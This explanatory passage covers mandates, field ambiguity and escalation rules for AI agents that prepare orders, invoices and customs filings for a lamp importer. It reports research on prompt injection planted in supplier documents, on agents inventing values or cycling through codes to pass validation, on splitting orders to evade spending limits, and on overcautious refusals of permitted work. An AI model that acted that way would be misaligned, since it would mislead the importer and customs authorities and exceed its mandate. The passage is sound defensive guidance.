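| Limit per document | $30,000 per order, $10,000 per sales invoice; orders that meet the same need count as one |
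| Limit per day | $40,000 in orders, $25,000 in sales invoices |
| Limit for the whole term | $60,000 in orders |
| Fields the agent may decide | Quantity up to 2,500 lamps, unit price up to $12.50, delivery date within eight weeks; invoice numbers, dates and totals |
| Fields only a person may decide | Tariff code, customs value, country of origin, importer of record, tax rate, bank details, and any change to the standard contract terms |
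| Start and expiry | 4 January 2027 to 5 p.m. on 31 March 2027; the agent then stops and passes open drafts to the purchasing manager |
| Delegation | One named sub-agent may read documents and extract data; it may not send anything, and the same limits and stop orders apply to it |
| Credential | The agent's own account in the importing company's name, without rights to pay or to file with customs; never an employee's login |
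| Questions and changes | The purchasing manager answers questions, or the deputy if two hours pass; only the manager may change the mandate, and only in the mandate record |
| Stopping | The manager, the deputy or a finance officer may stop the agent at any time |

Without the limit for the whole term, the agent could send one $24,000 order every working day and stay within the other two limits. After two weeks it would have ordered $240,000 worth of lamps, the same total as the order for 20,000 lamps.

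The rule about orders for the same need also prevents an agent from splitting a purchase to stay under the limit. Suppose the supplier offers 3,000 lamps at $11.40 each, which comes to $34,200 and saves $1,800 on the usual price. This may well be a good deal, but it is over the limit, so the agent has to ask. Two orders for 1,500 lamps would cost $17,100 each and pass every numerical check, but splitting the order this way would ignore the purpose of the limit. OpenAI said in 2025 that an agent must ask for approval before going outside the agreed scope, however much the user might gain.

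Some of these terms belong in software that the model cannot change. The ordering system can enforce the amounts, the list of counterparties and the expiry, so it will reject a $34,200 order even if the supplier persuades the agent to place it. It cannot easily detect whether two orders meet the same need, so the importer depends on the agent's interpretation of the mandate, and someone should review the sent orders about once a week. AuthorizationBench does not estimate how much a mandate like this would help, because its tasks were designed without the written boundary or the technical barrier.

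The row on changes is there because an agent reads a lot of text by other people. If a supplier's PDF contains the line "pre-approved up to $100,000", that line does not authorize the agent to spend the money. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, though a user can give them some. A manager who writes "follow the supplier's instructions on ordering" gives the supplier's text some authority, perhaps without meaning to.

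Sub-agents should share the agent's limits rather than each get a copy. If the importer later lets two sub-agents send orders and each has its own $40,000 daily limit, the total daily limit becomes $80,000.

Giving the agent its own account also lets the importer shut the agent off without locking out an employee, and see in the log which orders came from software. If the agent uses the manager's login, every order looks like the manager's, and the supplier has good reason to infer that each one has the manager's authority.

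### What developers publish about scope

The companies that train the models also publish guidance on scope and human control. Under OpenAI's 2025 guidance, the agent and the user should share an understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or affect in pursuing them, and when it must pause. Every scope needs a timer after which the agent stops, and sub-agents work under the same scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before it books anything.

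OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that faithfulness to human intent is now the foundation, and that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks for good judgment in situations that instructions "don't explicitly address", combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. This request leaves open how much an agent may do in those situations.

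Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One addition, which applies directly to the split lamp order, is that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz disliked the move, though it may change little, given what users could already permit. An importer should still be careful with instructions like "do whatever it takes to get the lamps here by Friday". Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a new section on human oversight, under which the model should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

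Microsoft is stricter in the draft code of conduct it published for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and wants a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to revise the code to guide development from 2027.

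Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its Claude models should act and why. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes doing only what it has permission to do. Anthropic also acknowledges that waiting for people can take a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as by making its choices clear and reversible, and to take special care just before a destructive step.

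Suppose an entry summary is due on Friday evening, the agent has prepared it, and neither the manager nor the deputy answers. Microsoft's draft suggests letting the task fail. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the agent must seek approval and may not file without it. Anthropic's approach suggests that the agent try other ways to reach someone while it gets everything else ready. None of the three gives the agent a good reason to file without approval, so having a third phone number in the mandate matters more to the importer than the differences between them.

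Models also do not fully follow the specifications their developers publish. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI measured compliance with earlier versions of the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those scores cover everything in the Spec, including tone and personality, so they do not measure how often a model exceeds its authority.

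OpenAI adds other controls to training in the always-on agents it sells, called dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that let users set what a dot may do by itself, and a separate check before it acts. An importer has to supply its own version of those rules, since no developer knows that the importer needs 2,000 lamps a quarter.

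## Filling in fields whose meaning is unclear

The mandate lets the lamp agent fill in prices, dates and invoice totals by itself, but the agent can be allowed to fill in a field without knowing what belongs there. Suppose an Australian wholesaler sells a shop A$6,000 of lamps plus 10% goods and services tax (GST), and the shop has already paid a A$2,000 deposit. The total with tax is A$6,600, and the shop still owes A$4,600.

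The wholesaler's agent prepares the invoice in a format from Peppol, a network and set of standards for electronic invoices. Peppol's *Document totals* has separate fields for the sum of the invoice lines, the total without tax, the total with tax, the amount already paid and the amount due. Peppol's *Amount due for payment* gives the rule that software uses to check them:

amount due = total with tax − amount paid + rounding

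If the agent enters A$2,000 as paid and A$6,600 as due, the invoice fails the check. If it leaves out the amount paid, which is an optional field, the sum becomes 6,600 − 0 + 0 and the invoice passes. The wholesaler then bills the shop for A$2,000 it has already paid. No check of the invoice alone can catch this, because the only record of the deposit is in the wholesaler's bank account.

Passing a schema check is weak evidence that the values are correct, because language models often produce data that fits a schema and is still wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared each value with the correct one. GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score, produced output that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 46.9% of its answers had every value right. The best model on ordinary text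 got 83.0% of individual values right, and the best on text from scanned pages got 67.2%. The scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American") and most of the texts came from Wikipedia, so error rates for invoices may differ.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

On an invoice with no tax and no deposit, all of Peppol's totals except the amount paid are the same number. An agent can therefore confuse these fields for months before it makes a visible mistake. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, found models making this kind of error with data from a hotel booking system, which had fields called "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy". Similar field names were among the four main causes of the 50 failures they examined from GPT-4o and a Llama model. Those models are old now, but business software still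 has fields like these. Models can also confuse values that sit close together on a page. In one example from *OCR or Not?* (2026), a model reading a delivery note entered a quantity of 7 instead of 13, apparently because the item number was right beside the quantity.

Units are often missing. Suppose the lamp supplier sends a shipment to Britain with a packing list that gives the weight as "4,400". For some British import filings, *Group 6*, a page of government guidance on identifying goods, requires the gross mass in kilograms. If the supplier meant pounds, the correct figure is about 1,996 kg, but 4,400 would also be a valid entry. A dollar sign alone is also ambiguous. Peppol requires a three-letter currency code, but accepts both USD and CAD. If a Canadian dollar is worth US$0.72 (an invented rate), an invoice for "$24,000" could be for either US$24,000 or US$17,280.

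An invoice dated 03/04/2027 with 30 days to pay is due on 3 April if the supplier writes the month first, and on 3 May if it writes the day first. Developers often tell the model to return dates as year-month-day, but the model still has to work out which number is the month. The new format can also hide the problem, since nobody who sees "2027-03-04" in the system will know that the original was unclear. Many documents also have several dates. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of extracting payees, amounts, dates and banks from documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones because it tended to pick up every date on the page.

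Default values fill empty fields before anyone notices that information is missing. The billing format that Peppol (2025) released in November has "VAT" as the default tax scheme, which is harmless because the format tells everyone to use that value. Ordering software that copies the country of origin from the last order is riskier. If the supplier has since moved production from Vietnam to China, the old value is wrong but will still be accepted. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts an agent as failing if it lacks a critical fact and proceeds with a default without telling the user.

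An empty optional field can mean "none", "unknown" or "does not apply". The prompt in *OCR or Not?* instructed the model to skip any field it had doubts about and return empty strings. This is a sensible way to avoid guesses, but a warehouse clerk then can't tell whether a number was missing from the delivery note or the model couldn't read it.

### Forced choices

Some fields only accept a code from a fixed list, and the list may not match the law. Australian GST law does not use Peppol's tax codes, so A-NZ Peppol's *Use of Tax Category Codes in Australia* (2024) explains how to apply them. Four of the codes put no tax on the invoice:

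| Code | Name | When an Australian seller uses it |
|---|---|---|
| E | Exempt from tax | "Input-taxed" supplies, which carry no GST |
| Z | Zero rated goods | GST-free sales, except exports |
| G | Free export item | GST-free exports |
| O | Outside scope of tax | The seller is not registered for GST and does not have to be |

The customer pays the same total under each code, so the total can't be used to work out which code is right. The legal difference is that a seller of GST-free goods can generally claim back the GST on its costs, while a seller of input-taxed supplies generally cannot. The short official definitions don't help much. In Peppol's *Duty or tax or fee category code (Subset of UNCL5305)*, code E means taxes are not applicable, and code O means they are not applicable "to the services". The European invoice standard, in the version published by the company GEFEG, is clearer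 about zero-rated goods, which are liable for tax at a rate of zero.

The wholesaler's lamps are an ordinary taxable sale, so all four codes are wrong, and an agent that picks one leaves A$600 of GST off the invoice. In some Peppol messages, such as orders and catalogues, the software does not check that the tax code exists. Peppol dropped the check to allow for tax systems outside the EU, according to its *release notes*.

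A model that does not know the answer will often choose a code anyway if the form requires one. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models questions that nobody could answer from the material, such as what people had said in reply to a post when the replies were missing. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 made up an answer in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in required fields with no option for missing evidence, it made up an answer in every trial, as did nine other models. With an "insufficient evidence" option added, GPT-5.5 never made up an answer, but all nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) still did in 60% to 100% of trials.

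The type of field also mattered. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The model chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A tax code is like the mood field because it also comes from a fixed list. Telling the model not to guess may not help. In the test with the missing replies, four of six models still guessed despite that instruction when the fields were required.

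None of these tests involved tax, and results varied a lot by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented public reactions in 90% of trials with required fields but never invented a customer's complaint. A business should therefore test its own forms, for example by deleting the country of origin from 20 old invoices and counting how often the agent fills one in.

Many lists end with "other". This normally means that the person filling in the form knows what the item is and that no specific category fits, so it is not a place for unknowns. Suppose the lamp supplier's invoice includes $1,500 of "other charges". If the money paid for shipping the lamps to the United States, it is usually not part of their customs value. If it paid for a mould to make them, it usually is, and at the 8% rate from the earlier example the importer owes another $120. (Tariff schedules have "other" categories as well, and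 their own rules for using them.)

### One term, several definitions

The same word can also have different meanings in different systems. According to the *Briefing note on the importance of Semantics within Trade Facilitation* (2019) from UN/CEFACT, the UN body that sets standards for trade data, recipients can interpret even "consignor" and "consignee" differently. If the importer sends its lamps to a warehouse company that stores them for a shop, the carrier may treat the warehouse company as the consignee, while a government form may use "consignee" to mean the buyer. An agent that copies the consignee from one document into the "consignee" field of another may therefore name the wrong company.

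The British definition of gross mass includes packaging but not containers. It includes pallets if the transport documents count them, unless the pallet is a separate item on the filing or the licence is based on gross weight. A supplier's "gross weight" may follow a different rule. The *Key trade documents and data elements report*, from the International Chamber of Commerce's Digital Standards Initiative, describes some invoice standards as conflicting. They differ in how they identify companies, write dates, countries and currencies, and define the data itself.

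In 2019, UN/CEFACT doubted that AI could work out what less common fields correspond to, because it would need enormous amounts of data. That objection is weaker now that models can make a reasonable guess from a field's name and description. But a particular customs authority may not use a term like "consignee" in its usual sense, so the guess could still be wrong.

### Who benefits from an unclear field

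UN/CEFACT also warned that traders can match their data to the wrong government fields, either by accident or deliberately and perhaps undetectably. The other party to a deal can do the same, and an agent can make the same mismatch without anyone intending it.

| Gap | Counterparty | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar field names | Puts the total before a discount where the buyer's software looks for the amount due | Declares the balance after a deposit as the full price | Uses the first total that passes |
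| Missing unit or currency | Quotes "dollars", then demands the more valuable kind | Reads US dollars as Canadian to lower the duty | Assumes the same unit as last time |
| Date order | Claims the earlier due date and adds a late fee | Reads a date so that a late claim looks timely | Applies its usual date format |
| Default | Leaves the old country of origin in place after moving production | Keeps an exemption that has ended | Accepts whatever is already there |
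| Optional field | Omits a credit that it owes | Omits a payment that would raise the customs value | Skips every field that isn't required |
| Fixed list of codes | Asks for a tax-free code it does not qualify for | Chooses a code with no tax | Tries codes until one passes |
| "Other" | Hides a fee the contract does not allow | Puts a dutiable cost there | Uses it for "unknown" |
| Term with two definitions | Uses the definition that makes its delivery look complete | Uses the one with the lower duty | Matches fields by name |

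The counterparty usually presents its interpretation of an unclear field as helpful advice. A supplier might write, "Customs normally wants the weight without packaging." That could be an honest mistake, or the supplier might want the shipment to match a permit. Either way, the agent should treat the message as the supplier's opinion and look up the field's definition.

Pressure from the principal is harder for the agent to resist because the agent is supposed to follow the principal's instructions. A manager may tell it to look for the lowest duty the law allows, but cannot authorize it to enter "Vietnam" as the origin of a lamp made in China, because the instruction doesn't change where the lamp was made.

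The agent can also make a false statement by trying to get a document accepted. Suppose it submits a draft, gets an error message listing the permitted tax codes, and tries each one until the draft passes. The document then gives the sale a tax status that the agent chose only because it passed validation. After a rejection, the agent should be free to correct formatting errors, such as a missing decimal point, but it should need new evidence to change what the document states.

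### Defensible readings and misstatements

A reading is defensible if it fits both the official definition and the known facts, and if an informed person could reach it without knowing which answer costs less. Suppose the British shipment weighs 1,996 kg, including 120 kg of pallets, and neither exception for pallets applies. If the weight in the transport documents includes the pallets, the gross mass is 1,996 kg, and entering 1,876 kg is a misstatement. If the documents are unclear about this, someone might reasonably argue for either figure. But the agent should ask the carrier, who probably knows, before relying on an argument.

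If two readings of a field remain after all the checking, the business may choose the cheaper one, provided it would be willing to show the authority how it reached that reading. It should also use the same reading when that reading costs more. An importer is inconsistent if it includes packaging in "gross mass" when a permit has a minimum weight but leaves it out when a fee depends on weight.

If customs disagrees with a defensible reading of a field, the importer owes the difference in duty, though a record of its reasoning should help show that it took reasonable care. An invented value is worse, even if it happens to be right. If the agent guesses "Vietnam" and the lamps did come from Vietnam, the person who certified the entry still had no basis for doing so.

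### What better schemas fix

Stricter schemas prevent some errors. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a small model a set of software-repair tasks and described its tools either in prose or in a formal schema with the same information. With the schema, the average number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but the average number of valid calls that were inappropriate for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The combined average rose from 6.32 to 6.75.

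Part of that rise may have occurred because more calls passed the validator and could then be wrong in other ways. Detailed error messages made no difference to either count. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and completed none of the tasks, so the study is weak evidence about how a strong model would do. It does illustrate why a falling rejection rate is a poor measure of whether an agent's documents are getting better.

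A schema can also mislead the model. Most schemas let developers attach a description to each field, and models treat these descriptions as instructions. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories. The category names were made up, so the models had to rely on the definitions. Lin put the correct definitions in the main instructions but swapped them in the schema. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 52.5% to 7%. GPT-4.1's fell by only about three points.

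Lin tested only one field and used completely wrong definitions, but real descriptions are more likely to be slightly out of date. Still, if the importer instructs the agent to include packaging and the software vendor's description reads "weight of goods only", the weight the agent enters may depend on which model the importer uses. Lin recommends keeping one master definition and generating both the instructions and the description from it.

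Even a correct schema can be hard for a model to use. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,748 tasks, rearranging the tools in up to 32 ways without changing what they could do. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%. For the two commercial models, which were tested on 13 of the arrangements, the rate varied by 32 percentage points. If a vendor merges "create invoice" and "create credit note" into one function, the importer should test its agent again, even though the invoices have not changed.

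### Planted text in compliance documents

A counterparty can place text in a document to change what the agent enters, which is a form of prompt injection. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested this on six tasks in which a model turns one industrial document into another. In the customs task, the model read a shipping manifest and produced tariff codes and warnings about restricted substances. The other tasks covered product data, chemical safety, maintenance, supplier quotes and quality inspections.

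The researchers put the planted text either in the source document or at the end of the model's instructions. It was meant to make the model ignore its task, leave something out, change a true value, break the schema or reveal confidential information. Across five models and 3,000 trials, the attacks succeeded 65.1% of the time. Customs had the lowest rate of the six tasks, at 59.0%. Attacks in the source document, the part a supplier controls, succeeded in 57.0% of trials, against 73.2% for attacks added to the instructions.

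The most robust model, a version of Claude Sonnet, was vulnerable mainly to attempts to make it change a true value, which worked in 45% of trials. Attempts to make it omit something worked 5% of the time, and attempts to override its task never worked. Attempts to make GPT-4o change a true value worked every time.

Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification succeeds because it looks like a normal request. Businesses do send corrections, and an agent that ignored them all would file figures it had reason to think were wrong. So screening for suspicious commands is unlikely to be enough. The agent also has to check whether a correction is true, and Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources.

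The 65.1% is not a reliable estimate of the risk for a customs agent today, because three of the five models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The paper calls its Claude model "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in one place and "Claude Sonnet 5" in another, so it is unclear which model the 45% refers to. It also reports 3,000 trials, but the numbers of documents, wordings and models it describes would give 4,500.

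The scoring adds some uncertainty because a program checked the output for signs of the planted text, so a model that quoted the text in a warning might have been counted as fooled. In one trial, Claude reported an attempt to change a supplier's price, ignored it and used the real total of $11,040. In another, it warned about a planted confidential reference and repeated the reference in the warning. False corrections were harder to resist than obvious commands, and this is the finding most likely to hold for newer models.

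### A procedure for each field

The agent should begin with the official definition in force on the filing date. For a US entry summary, the eCFR requires the statistical information specified in the tariff schedule's General Statistical Notes. For EU transit declarations, the data requirements are in Annex B to Delegated Regulation 2015/2446, according to the EU-CTC Joint Committee, which oversees the common transit convention. The ICC Digital Standards Initiative's *Key Trade Documents and Data Elements (KTDDE)* is a useful online glossary, but a customs authority's own definition takes priority. Old editions stay online, so if a search turns up U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *CBP Form 7501 Instructions* (2012) in a library archive, the agent should check for a newer version before relying on them.

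Next, the agent records each value's source document, page, original wording and any conversion. "1,996 kg" is much easier to check if the record also shows "4,400, packing list, page 1, read as pounds". Lin found that making a model write out its reasoning before the answer raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points on models that had room to improve. A draft form should therefore put the evidence field before the value.

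The agent then compares the value with a second document, preferably one issued by a different party. An invoice and a packing list from the same supplier may both repeat the same database error, whereas the carrier's figure comes from its own weighing of the goods. If a single file contains both machine-readable data and a page for people to read, agreement between the two is even weaker evidence.

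If the agent still can't determine a value, it marks the field "unknown". Official forms often have no such option, but the importer can use its own draft form that accepts "unknown" in every field, with software that blocks submission until someone resolves it. *FinReporting* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for company accounts, in which a model can keep a value, repair it if evidence in the filing supports the change, or send it to a person. Accuracy rose only from 89.4% to 90.2% on US filings and did not improve on Japanese ones, so the main benefit is probably that people can see which values are doubtful.

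Finally, the agent states which reading it chose and asks a person if another plausible reading would change the money or the legal status. (How much a question has to be worth before the agent interrupts someone is a separate calculation.) For the lamp supplier's documents, the record might look like this:

| Field | Original wording | Second source | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross mass, British shipment | "4,400" | Carrier's document: 1,996 kg, pallets included | Reads it as pounds, enters 1,996 kg and notes the conversion |
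| Invoice date | "03/04/2027" | The invoice arrived by email on 4 March | Enters 4 March and notes the reading |
| Currency | "$24,000" | The signed contract specifies US dollars | Enters USD |
| Country of origin | Blank; the last order had "Vietnam" | None | Leaves it unknown and asks the supplier for proof; a person decides |
| Other charges | "$1,500" | The contract mentions a new mould | Asks, because $120 of duty may depend on it |

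## Deciding when to stop and ask a person

For the lamp documents, the agent had two questions for people: where the lamps were made, and what the $1,500 of "other charges" was for. It could have asked dozens more. Each question takes somebody's time, so the agent needs a way to tell which are worth asking.

### Three reasons to ask

The agent may have to ask because it lacks permission. The supplier's offer of 3,000 lamps for $34,200 is over the $30,000 limit, so the agent needs approval even though it knows exactly what it would order. It may also lack a fact, such as the country of origin, which the purchasing manager's approval would not supply. Or it may have every fact but face a judgement that the mandate reserves for a person. If a lamp is part metal and part plastic, for example, somebody has to decide which material determines the tariff code, and the importer has left that decision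 to an officer or a customs broker.

An agent should put one decision in each question, because different decisions often go to different people and a message that mixes them tends to get half an answer. In *DelegationBench*, a test of when agents ask, Pochampally (2026) sent the same reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action", to 227 questions from AI agents. The agent went ahead after 97.5% of the questions that asked only for permission (117 of 120), 75.0% of those that mixed permission with a request for information, 65.0% of those that offered an alternative and 33.3% of those about timing. The agents that held back were not necessarily at fault, since "yes" doesn't answer a question about which of two dates to use.

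An agent should refuse rather than ask when no answer could make an entry acceptable. If the manager tells it to enter a false country of origin, asking "Are you sure?" only encourages the manager to say yes. The agent should decline to make that entry, explain why and carry on with the rest of the form.

Models sometimes refuse when they should ask for permission. Pochampally had two models read the reasons that other models gave for 146 refusals, and both classed 41 of the refusals as really about missing permission. If an agent says "I can't do that" when it only needs approval, a manager may abandon a lawful order, or learn to push back against every refusal, including the ones that matter.

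### What a question is worth

The mandate requires the agent to ask about the tariff code no matter how confident it is. Suppose the importer is considering letting the agent choose a code when it is confident enough. How confident should the agent have to be?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out the usual rule. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is the chance of an error times its cost. If it asks, the business pays for the review. Assuming the reviewer always gets it right, the agent should ask when

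chance of error × cost of error > cost of review

which is the same as asking when the chance of error is above the cost of review divided by the cost of error.

If the agent enters the 3% code for the lamps and the 8% code is correct, the entry understates the duty by $1,200. The penalty for carelessness could reach twice the missing duty, or $2,400. Correcting the entry might take another $600 of work, which brings the cost of the error to $3,000. (This excludes the $1,200, because the importer owes it either way.) A review costs $30, so it is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1% (30 ÷ 3,000). If the agent sees a 10% chance that the code is wrong, the expected loss is $300, ten times the cost of a review, so it should ask.

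The $2,400 is a maximum, and customs may well impose less. Even if an error cost only $1,000, the threshold would be 3% and the agent would still ask a person.

Reviewers make mistakes too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) extends the rule to a fallible helper, which in that paper is a stronger model. The agent asks when its own chance of being right is lower than the helper's chance minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. If the broker gets 95% of lamp codes right and a review costs 1% as much as an error, the threshold is 95% − 1% = 94%, so an agent that is 90% sure should ask.

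### Why truthfulness stays outside the sum

The calculation so far assumes that customs discovers every mistake. If it discovers only 5% of them, the expected loss at 10% doubt is 10% × 5% × $3,000 = $15. That is less than the $30 cost of a review, so under the rule the agent should file. A review would now be worth its cost only if the agent's doubt exceeded 20%, even though the agent knows no more about the lamps than before.

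Counting the duty makes this worse. If the low code is wrong and nobody notices, the importer keeps $1,200, which at these odds has an expected value of 10% × 95% × $1,200 = $114. An agent that minimized the importer's costs this way would learn to guess in the importer's favor in the fields that customs rarely checks.

Under US law, the duty to be truthful does not depend on the odds of being caught. Section 1592 of the customs title, as reproduced by OpenJurist, a public legal archive, prohibits material false statements made through negligence, whether or not they cost the government any duty. So the importer has to set some conditions before anyone does a calculation. The agent may not enter a value it believes is false or has no evidence for, and it may not skip a check or signature the law requires. The calculation can add to the questions these conditions require, but it cannot remove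 any of them. It should also use the full $3,000, as though customs will find every error.

No filing is ever free of doubt, and the law requires reasonable care, not certainty, which is why the sum is useful. An agent that has read the data sheet and the tariff notes and has half a percent of doubt left isn't guessing, and it can choose the code if its mandate allows. But if it has 10% doubt that a five-minute question would settle, filing without asking is hard to describe as reasonable care.

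### One mistake in twelve shipments

The importer buys lamps every quarter, so a tariff code that the agent saves for reuse will go into twelve entries over three years. With a 1% chance of error, the expected loss is $30 per entry, or $360 in all.

If the risk came from unrelated typing slips, the importer would need twelve reviews to remove it, and at a total cost of $360 they would only break even. But a saved code is either right every time or wrong every time, so one $30 review can show which. The threshold therefore falls to 30 ÷ 36,000, or about 0.08%. The worst case is also much bigger, because all twelve errors occur together and cost up to $36,000.

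Section 1592 offers some protection when software repeats an error. According to the official text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, clerical errors are not violations unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct, and "mere nonintentional repetition by an electronic system" of such an error is not a pattern. That fits software that copies a mistyped digit, but probably not an agent that read the product description and chose the wrong code. The repetition also stops being unintentional once somebody notices the error. The agent should therefore ask a person before it saves a doubtful value, and if a doubt comes up later, it should hold every draft that uses the value.

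### Whether models can apply the rule

To use the rule, an agent needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, lenders would approve loans, or readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The researchers also used a set of moral dilemmas as an extra check. Each model made a prediction, saw it again, and then chose to act on it or pass the case to a person.

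In most runs the model also got a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate the threshold at which each model referred half of its cases to a person. For GPT-5-mini the threshold was 53%, so it acted on predictions only slightly better than chance. For Llama 3.3 70B it was over 100%, so the model would have referred most cases even with a perfect hint. Model size did not predict the threshold, since the smaller GPT-5-nano had one of 91%. An importer that switches to another model in the same family may therefore find that it refers cases to a person much more or less often.

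Without the hint, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide large errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average and was right 78% of the time, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan cases and 27 points too high on one group of comments.

Telling the models how bad errors were helped some of them. The researchers told them that a wrong action was four times as bad as a review, which meant a model should act only if it was at least 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without this information and 63.9% with it. It scored 61.9% with extended reasoning alone and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both.

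Training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost and comparing it with the cost of review. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which they had left out of training. When they removed the hint, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with accuracy figures it had made up. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

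So a model can learn the sum, but someone has to supply the error rate, and for tariff codes that is difficult. If an importer checked 300 of the agent's codes and found no errors at all, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 1%. A business with four lamp shipments a year will never have that much evidence. The rule is better suited to frequent, cheap fields such as delivery dates, where the importer can count mistakes. For rare and expensive fields, a written trigger is safer than the agent's opinion of itself. (The models in this study are old now, and every task was a yes-or-no prediction, but newer models face the same shortage of evidence.)

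### What agents do without a written rule

DelegationBench covers the more common situation, in which nobody has stated a threshold. It has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, each meant to differ in one respect: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or who will see it. Pochampally ran each of ten models through every scenario five times.

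Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action, but they could always ask the user a question. Every model asked less often than when it was only judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell the least, from 19.2% to 15.8%.

The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Listing "ask for permission" as an option may make a model more likely to choose it, and ordinary work comes with no such list. Either way, an importer has to watch its agent work, because it will learn little by asking the agent, "Would you check with me before doing this?"

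High agreement with people can also mislead. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with the human labels more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. An agent could similarly pass a test by stopping whenever it sees the word "payment". A better test is to change one fact in a document, such as the amount, and check whether the agent's decision changes when it should.

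The three computer science students who labelled the scenarios also disagreed with one another. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, two agreed on another 70, and all three differed on the remaining 7. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.437 when choosing among the four responses and 0.543 on the simpler question of whether to act.

They were especially tolerant of agents that did more than the user had asked. In one pair, the user either tells the agent to move a meeting or only asks it to look for conflicts. When the instruction no longer covered the action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, but the students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. Some of what looks like bad judgement in a model may therefore be a real difference in what people want. (Three students are also a poor guide to what purchasing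 managers want.)

Models made few mistakes when the rules were written down. Pochampally gave three of them explicit policies on a separate set of cases, and their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six mistakes were unnecessary questions. The policies were simple and artificial, so a real mandate with exceptions will be harder to follow, but the result is a good reason for an importer to write down when its agent should ask.

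### Triggers for the lamp agent

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking prohibitions first, then the list of actions that need no approval, and sending everything else to a person. With this order, a gap in the rules leads to a question and not to an action. The lamp agent can go straight ahead with routine orders and invoices inside its mandate. It should stop for these:

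| What the agent finds | What it needs | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| A step outside the mandate, such as a $34,200 order | Permission | Purchasing manager |
| A required value that no record contains | A fact, with proof | Supplier or carrier; a person decides if the field is reserved |
| Two documents that disagree, such as 2,000 lamps on the invoice and 1,900 on the packing list | A fact | Warehouse or carrier |
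| Two defensible readings that lead to different duty, tax or legal rights | A judgement | Officer or customs broker |
| A price or quantity far from the usual one, even within the limits | Permission | Purchasing manager |
| New bank details for a known supplier | A fact, confirmed through a phone number already on file | Finance officer |
| A doubtful value that later documents will reuse | A judgement | Whoever is responsible for the field |
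| A letter that contradicts something the importer has filed | A judgement, at once | Officer or customs broker |

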